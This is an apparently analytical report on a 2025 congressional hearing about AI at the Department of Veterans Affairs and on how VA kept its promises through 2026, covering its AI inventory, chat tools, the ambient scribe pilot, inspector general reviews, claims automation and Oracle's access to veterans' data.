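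At the end of the hearing, Barrett asked whether VA deleted the recordings that ambient scribes made of medical visits. Worthington said VA had procedures for this but he did not have the details, and he took the question for the record.

Budzinski returned to the issue of notifying veterans about AI, which had caused the sharpest dispute of 2024. The ambient scribe pilot would ask patients to opt in, but she asked how veterans would learn about less visible uses of AI, such as in benefit decisions. Worthington said VA was relying on its published strategy and AI use case inventory. She asked whether VA could draw veterans' attention to this information. He said VA listened to veterans' feedback, but veterans can't give feedback on AI they don't know is being used.

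Mohammad Ghassemi, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, proposed a stricter standard, which the inventory falls far short of. He compared disclosure to a nutrition label and thought patients should be able to see, before consenting to care, which parts of it came from a model, a research paper or a clinician's judgment.

### Accuracy and the $7 billion error

Budzinski said that, according to VA's inspector general, an automated tool for processing benefit claims had led to "at least $7 billion in improper payments". The correct figure is at least $6.8 million. She probably meant "million", and nobody at the hearing corrected her.

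Her account of the cause was also too simple. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans’ Benefits Payments Should Take Effect* (2025) concerns how staff chose the start dates for payments under a 2022 law that expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. From a sample of 100 claims, the inspector general estimated that staff had chosen the wrong date in 24 percent of the 131,000 claims completed in the law's first year. Two tools for working out the dates were unreliable, one because it was outdated and the other because it could not account for recent changes in the law. But VBA had also given its staff too little guidance and training. The inspector general described the tools as automated, not as AI.

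A later review by the VA Office of Inspector General gives better support to her worry about automation. It examined automated decisions on survivors' benefits and found legal errors in at least 2 percent of them, with an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments.

Budzinski then asked Worthington how VA would measure the accuracy of its AI. He said VA was recording every use case and its owner so that colleagues in VHA could follow up regularly, and that the health system was already good at this kind of monitoring. He did not name a measure of accuracy or a level of error at which VA would stop using a tool. He also did not say who would check the benefits software, although a benefits tool had prompted the question.

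### Unready sites, scattered data and bias

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, doubted that the inventory reflected all of VA. He described VA's 172 facilities as separate silos and said that several had told him they lacked the infrastructure for AI. Worthington replied that facilities across the country were using AI, many of them through medical devices, though he agreed that VA had trouble standardizing its systems. They could both have been right, because the inventory counts kinds of tools, and 227 tools could be in use somewhere in VA without any one hospital having more than a few.

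Luttrell asked whether VA should connect its sites before bringing in AI. "We cannot wait, because AI is here, whether we are ready or not," Worthington said. He expected nearly everything VA bought to include AI, and wanted standard tools that every site could use.

They then discussed whether VA could keep all its data in one place. Worthington said its health data was already "pretty consolidated" and cited REACH VET as a model built from a central data warehouse. Luttrell asked whether a doctor in Conroe, Texas, could query that warehouse about a patient and get a likely diagnosis. Worthington replied that "it gets complicated quickly". VA can build a model from pooled records even if it cannot give every doctor live answers from them. He said VA was investing in AI to search and summarize records. Sid Ghatak, of the trade group National Artificial Intelligence Association, warned that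 bad data was the main reason technology projects failed, and that only a department-wide effort could fix it.

Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, the only member present who had also questioned Worthington in January 2024, asked twice how confident he was that VA could standardize its AI after years of trouble with its electronic health records. Worthington said he was confident that VA was "approaching this in an enterprise approach", meaning that it ran structured pilots and then chose one product for everyone, instead of letting each medical center buy its own. He did not say how confident he was that this plan would work.

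She also asked what VA was doing about bias. Worthington said the budget office's requirements for high-impact AI included testing before deployment, to make sure a model worked well across demographic groups, and monitoring afterward. But M-25-21 had dropped the explicit requirement to test for differences between groups. When she pressed him on how VA was doing this, he said the owners of the use cases had committed to meeting the standards. He gave no test results and no example of a tool that VA had changed because of bias.

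### Staff, money and leadership

Budzinski said OIT planned to cut at least 20 percent of its workforce. Worthington agreed that technologists were "critically important" to government. Asked whether Secretary Doug Collins's remarks about support employees had made recruitment harder, he said instead that VA's mission attracted people. He said AI experts would make VA a better buyer of AI, and that the department was using federal fellowship programs to find them.

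Harris said OIT had asked for almost $300 million less for fiscal year 2026 and had reduced its staff by 931. According to her written statement, the 931 are full-time positions in VA's budget request, so the number is a planned reduction, not a count of people who had left. She said VA did not know what skills its technology staff had, so it could not work out which ones it lacked. VA had also told GAO that it needed more privacy officers.

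GAO had 26 open recommendations on VA's management of technology, including health records, software licenses and cybersecurity staff. AI at VA depends on the same systems and people, but the recommendations do not show that any particular AI tool is unsafe. The recommendation to correct the AI inventory was separate from these 26.

The VA still had no permanent chief information officer in September, which Harris called "hugely problematic" because that person decides which technology projects come first. In July, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *VA Office of Information and Technology Organizational Structure and Priorities* (2025), Eddie Pool was the acting chief information officer and Barrett was looking forward to the confirmation of Ryan Cote, Trump's nominee.

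Budzinski asked whether VA, with its current money and staff, could add more AI on top of its other modernization projects. Worthington thought it could, but described "a tough environment" in which everything competed for resources. As an agency witness, he could hardly have criticized the president's budget request, so his answer is weak evidence of whether the cuts would do harm.

### Six employees and veterans' data

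Budzinski named six people she linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. She said there had been reports that certain employees had access to VA data and may have used it for AI. Worthington said he had "come across several of them". He believed they were VA employees, and said people had sometimes also introduced them as part of DOGE.

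She asked whether any of them had accessed patients' records or other personal information. "I am not aware," he said. She asked whether they had ever told him, or anyone he knew, to duplicate data. Speaking only for himself, he said no. Finally, she asked him to commit that no veteran's data had left VA. He answered that, as far as he understood, all VA employees followed its security procedures.

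None of this is evidence that the six misused data, and Worthington may have had no way of knowing whether they did. But he did not give Budzinski the assurance she wanted. Mark Takano, the full committee's senior Democrat, had sent VA a letter about the six in June, and in her closing remarks Budzinski asked Worthington to help get a reply. The transcript records no response from him.

### What Worthington and Carey promised

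Some of these commitments come from the written statement, including everything with a 12-month deadline. Each witness also took one question for the record.

- Worthington said VA would update its AI use case inventory in December 2025 and include the results of its review of each use.
- He said VA would extend generative AI to all its staff within 12 months.
- He said every high-impact use would meet the administration's standards within the same 12 months.
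- He said VA would offer employees new AI training, also within 12 months.
- He said VA would begin testing ambient scribes at 10 sites in the fall of 2025.
- He promised to tell Barrett what VA does with the scribes' recordings.
- Carey promised to tell Budzinski how VA was measuring the burden on clinicians in the scribe pilot, and what its targets were.
- Carey said VA would keep monitoring the pilot for staff acceptance, veterans' trust and the software's performance.

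## What became of the commitments

In September 2025 Worthington promised that VA would update its AI use case inventory that December. VA released the update about a month late, at the end of January 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). Most other agencies were also late because of a government shutdown.

The new inventory had 367 uses, up from 227, but 72 of them were old uses that VA had retired since the 2024 edition. Excluding those, there were 295, an increase of 30 percent. MeriTalk reported that 138 of the 295 were deployed, 21 were in pilots, and 136 were still in development or being acquired. VA had 130 deployed uses in 2024, so that number had barely changed. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) wrongly described all 367 as operating. VA classified 215 of the 367, or 59 percent,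 as high-impact.

One of the retired tools, MARS, had sorted technical support tickets from the new electronic health record to find problems that might affect patient safety. VA had said in its 2024 inventory that checking the tickets by hand would become less feasible as more hospitals adopted the record. It retired the tool while preparing to resume the rollout, at 13 hospitals. Another AI tool, still in development, would analyze calls to the Veterans Crisis Line for signs of imminent suicide risk. VA officials had told Nextgov/FCW that AI for veterans in crisis was meant only to support staff. That statement is close to the commitment that Evan Carey did not give Nikki Budzinski.

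The entries themselves improved. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas 2026), testimony by GAO's chief scientist, confirmed that VA had carried out GAO's 2023 recommendation to include all the required information. VA also corrected Worthington's claim about colonoscopies, stating that the 21 percent increase was in the odds of finding an adenoma. GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care* still says that AI improves detection by 21 percent. It also says that AI cut deaths from opioid overdoses by 22 percent, but the trial behind that figure counted deaths from any cause.

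### The deadline for high-impact AI

Worthington had also promised that every high-impact use would meet the federal standards within 12 months, by September 2026. The White House budget office's deadline came first, on 3 April, and VA said it had complied. It posted a new version of the inventory with nine compliance fields filled in for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Homeland Security and Justice, by contrast, had posted no update, and the Department of Energy had relabeled its two deployed high-impact uses so that the rules no longer applied.

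VA moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to development. In January 2024, Matthew Rosendale had asked whether anyone at VA had ever rejected an AI use. The four withdrawals are the closest thing to an answer, but only a partial one, because VA may have made them for reasons other than safety.

The fields are VA's own account of how it carried out the required practices, and a completed field does not show that a test was good. By that account, VA kept the promise for the tools it had labeled high-impact. VA's inspector general thought it should have given two other important tools the same label.

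### Chat tools for all staff

The two tools were VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, general-purpose chatbots into which staff may enter patients' information. Worthington had told Congress in September 2025 that all employees already had access to generative AI. That was probably premature, because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wrote in its strategy, published the next month, that employees "currently have limited access" to general-purpose tools. By early 2026 VA GPT was open to all employees, and VA had met this commitment well before its deadline. VA GPT had over 95,000 users among the department's more than 400,000 employees.

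The inspector general's office began reviewing the clinical use of these tools in October 2025 and was worried enough to publish a warning before finishing. That warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, replied that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that VA staff always made the decisions about care.

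The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The reviewers interviewed leaders in VHA and OIT and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They used Copilot Chat to help review the material, then checked its output against the originals. They also examined 135 prompts (instructions for a chat tool) that staff had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarizing patients' care and 6 for other purposes. Nobody at VA checked such prompts centrally or tested how often they produced errors. VA also couldn't measure how much clinicians used the tools for patient care.

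The reviewers did not measure the error rate of VA's tools. They cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, who tested AI-written clinical notes outside VA and found invented content at a rate of 1.5 percent. They rated 44 percent of those inventions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody caught them. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the relevant sentences, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. VA's rates could be higher or lower, since they depend on the model and the prompt.

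VA OIG also searched VHA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and staff could not trace which records a chat tool had helped to write. VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for an AI category in 2025 but had not received a decision. The AI teams, including Worthington's, had not consulted the center when they introduced the chat tools. The center's AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the office that houses the National Artificial Intelligence Institute, which had three staff.

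VA had not labeled the chat tools high-impact, so the federal safeguards did not apply to them. VA's AI leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed the individual user's responsibility. VA OIG called the analogy flawed because a chat tool writes something new rather than finding existing pages. VA could argue more convincingly that a tool for general office work is not the principal basis for anyone's treatment, but it does treat the ambient scribe as high-impact, and the scribe also drafts notes for a clinician to check. VA could have kept the rules light for emails and treated drafting medical notes as a separate, high-impact use.

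VA OIG recommended that the under secretary for health define which clinical uses are permissible, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and build AI into patient safety monitoring and training. The under secretary, John Bartrum, agreed with the second and third recommendations and "in principle" with the first. He promised guidance by April 2027 on testing, monitoring and penalties for inappropriate use. VA had already added the patient safety center to an AI committee and begun work on an AI category for safety reports. It had also turned on web search in Copilot Chat before issuing the promised guidance. On its page for the report, VA OIG lists all three recommendations as open.

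Worthington had also promised new AI training for employees. VA OIG found regular online training in generative AI for health care. VA therefore kept this promise at least partly, though it is unclear how much of the training was new.

### The ambient scribe

VA began the scribe pilot on schedule, in October 2025, at 10 medical centers, according to ExecutiveBiz. The pilot used software from Abridge and Knowtex, which had both done well in the AI Tech Sprint that Worthington described in 2024. VA had first planned to use Abridge and Microsoft's Nuance, but Knowtex replaced Nuance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. Abridge's contract was reportedly worth $5.3 million.

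Carey had said VA would monitor staff acceptance, veterans' trust and the software's performance. Most of the public evidence on all three comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Rise8, a contractor hired to expand the system, reported less paperwork and strong approval from clinicians and veterans. Chuck Ritter, Abridge's manager for VA, said in a sponsored Becker's Hospital Review article, *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026), that the company's software was about to record its 400,000th VA visit in late June. At the Memphis medical center, 55 percent of primary care clinicians were using it. Richard Kynion, a VA doctor who leads the work in California, Nevada and Hawaii, said veterans' acceptance was "almost universal".

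These figures suggest that people like the scribe, but they don't show that its notes are accurate. Ritter said a national VA team audited a sample of notes and consistently ranked Abridge first for quality. Ritter gave no error rate, however, and the top-ranked company could still make many errors. A GAO study of AI for medical notes and coding, under way in the summer of 2026, may provide better evidence.

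*VA Doctors Can Finally Look You in the Eye* (Military.com, December 2025) says VA had piloted the scribe with more than 800,000 veterans over six months. That number is probably wrong, because the pilot was then about two months old and Abridge had recorded only half that many visits by the following June.

VA soon expanded its use of the AI scribe. The Orlando VA Health Care System (2026) announced it in January, and the VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System in Las Vegas did so in March in *Transforming care through conversation VA’s Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (2026). Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported on 14 September that VA wanted a department-wide contract by the end of the year. Eight days later, Abridge had a place on a $775.7 million contract, according to Pennic (2026) in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise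 Contract*. The contract covers both VA's old health record system and its new one. It fits the approach Worthington described to Congress, in which VA would run pilots and then buy for the whole department. VA kept its promise to test the scribe, but it committed to a purchase more than a hundred times the size of Abridge's pilot contract with little public evidence about the scribe's errors.

### Notice to veterans and answers to members

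VA uses the scribe to record visits only if the veteran gives permission, as Budzinski had understood it would. For less visible AI, Worthington pointed to the inventory in both 2024 and 2025, and veterans still have to find and read it themselves. VA has promised that guidance due in April 2027 will include "transparency mechanisms" for chat tools in clinical use. Worthington never set a date for general notice to veterans, so VA did not miss a deadline, but Rosendale's 2024 complaint still applies to most of VA's AI.

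It is unclear whether members received the written answers they were owed. Worthington had promised to tell Tom Barrett what VA does with the scribe's recordings, and Carey had promised Budzinski details of how VA was measuring the burden on clinicians. The appendix that the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs printed with the September 2025 transcript contains only the four witnesses' prepared statements. The committee printed it before the end of that year, so answers could have come later, or they could have gone to the members privately. It is also unclear whether Mark Takano received a reply to his June 2025 letter about the six employees linked to DOGE, as there is no public sign of one.

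### Worthington's departure

Worthington announced in March 2026 that he was leaving, about halfway through the 12 months he had set for most of his promises. Nextgov/FCW reported no dispute behind the decision. In a LinkedIn post about his departure, he called AI the most important technology shift since the internet and credited it with helping VHA clear a backlog of 70,000 applications. He said he planned "to be building at this frontier at scale" but did not say where.

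It is not clear who took over Worthington's two jobs, and Nextgov/FCW named no successor. Kimberly McManus, who had co-written a 2023 paper on large language models for his office, has spoken to GovCIO Media about VA's AI, but that does not show that McManus took either title. The chief AI officer's team continued after he left. Bartrum's plan of May 2026 chose the team and the National Artificial Intelligence Institute to jointly lead the group writing the rules for chat tools.

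### AI in disability claims, July 2026

Barrett and Budzinski's subcommittee returned to VA's AI on 13 July 2026, this time to discuss its use in disability claims, which Worthington had said little about. VA was now considering generative AI for sorting documents and for "preliminary adjudication", a first attempt at deciding a claim. Thomas warned that it is often unclear how such systems work, which could make errors harder to detect and complicate a veteran's appeal.

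A VA official told members that every disability claim was decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation", FedScoop reported. Budzinski replied that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which made it harder to keep people in charge. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that she also said some employees had told her the technology was producing incorrect information. These reports can't show how common the errors are, but they resemble the divided opinions that Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick's staff had heard at a claims office before the first hearing.

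The official's assurance covered only disability claims. VA does automate some decisions on benefits for the survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. Thomas told the subcommittee that the inspector general had found legal or procedural problems in almost all of the automated decisions and letters reviewed, especially in the notices VA has to send. A survivor who gets a defective letter may not know why VA made its decision or how to challenge it.

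VA has published an accuracy figure for at least one claims tool, though Worthington did not give one when Budzinski asked him about accuracy. The tool fills in answers on forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and an employee then completes the forms. VA reports that the tool is 98.12 percent accurate and has saved 54,581 hours on more than 181,000 forms, or about 18 minutes a form. If the accuracy rate is per form, the tool made mistakes on roughly 3,400 forms, which employees would have to catch while spending about 18 fewer minutes on each form.

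### Oracle and veterans' data, November 2026

Control of veterans' data, the main subject of Worthington's first hearing, came up again on 19 November 2026. The full committee had subpoenaed Oracle, which supplies VA's new health record, over a $17 billion increase in a contract originally worth $10 billion. *A 'signal' to government contractors* (Will, 2026) reported that members also accused Oracle of wanting veterans' records to train its AI.

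Budzinski said Oracle's sales team had been seeking commercial terms that "would virtually allow you to own this data". Takano said VA had told Congress of a "long and feisty" discussion with the company about using the data. Oracle's co-chief executive, Mike Sicilia, and its executive vice president, Seema Verma, said they did not know about that discussion. "We have zero access to the data of the veterans," Verma said. She said Oracle did not use the data for any purpose.

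Verma's denial does not fully answer Budzinski, because a company that does not use the data now could still be negotiating for the right to use it later. The contract terms would settle whether VA's vendors have that right. Worthington said at his first hearing that VA would consider new contract language on vendors' use of its data, but he never described a new clause to members. Takano was expected to become the committee's chairman, which would put him in a stronger position to ask for one and for a reply to his letter.
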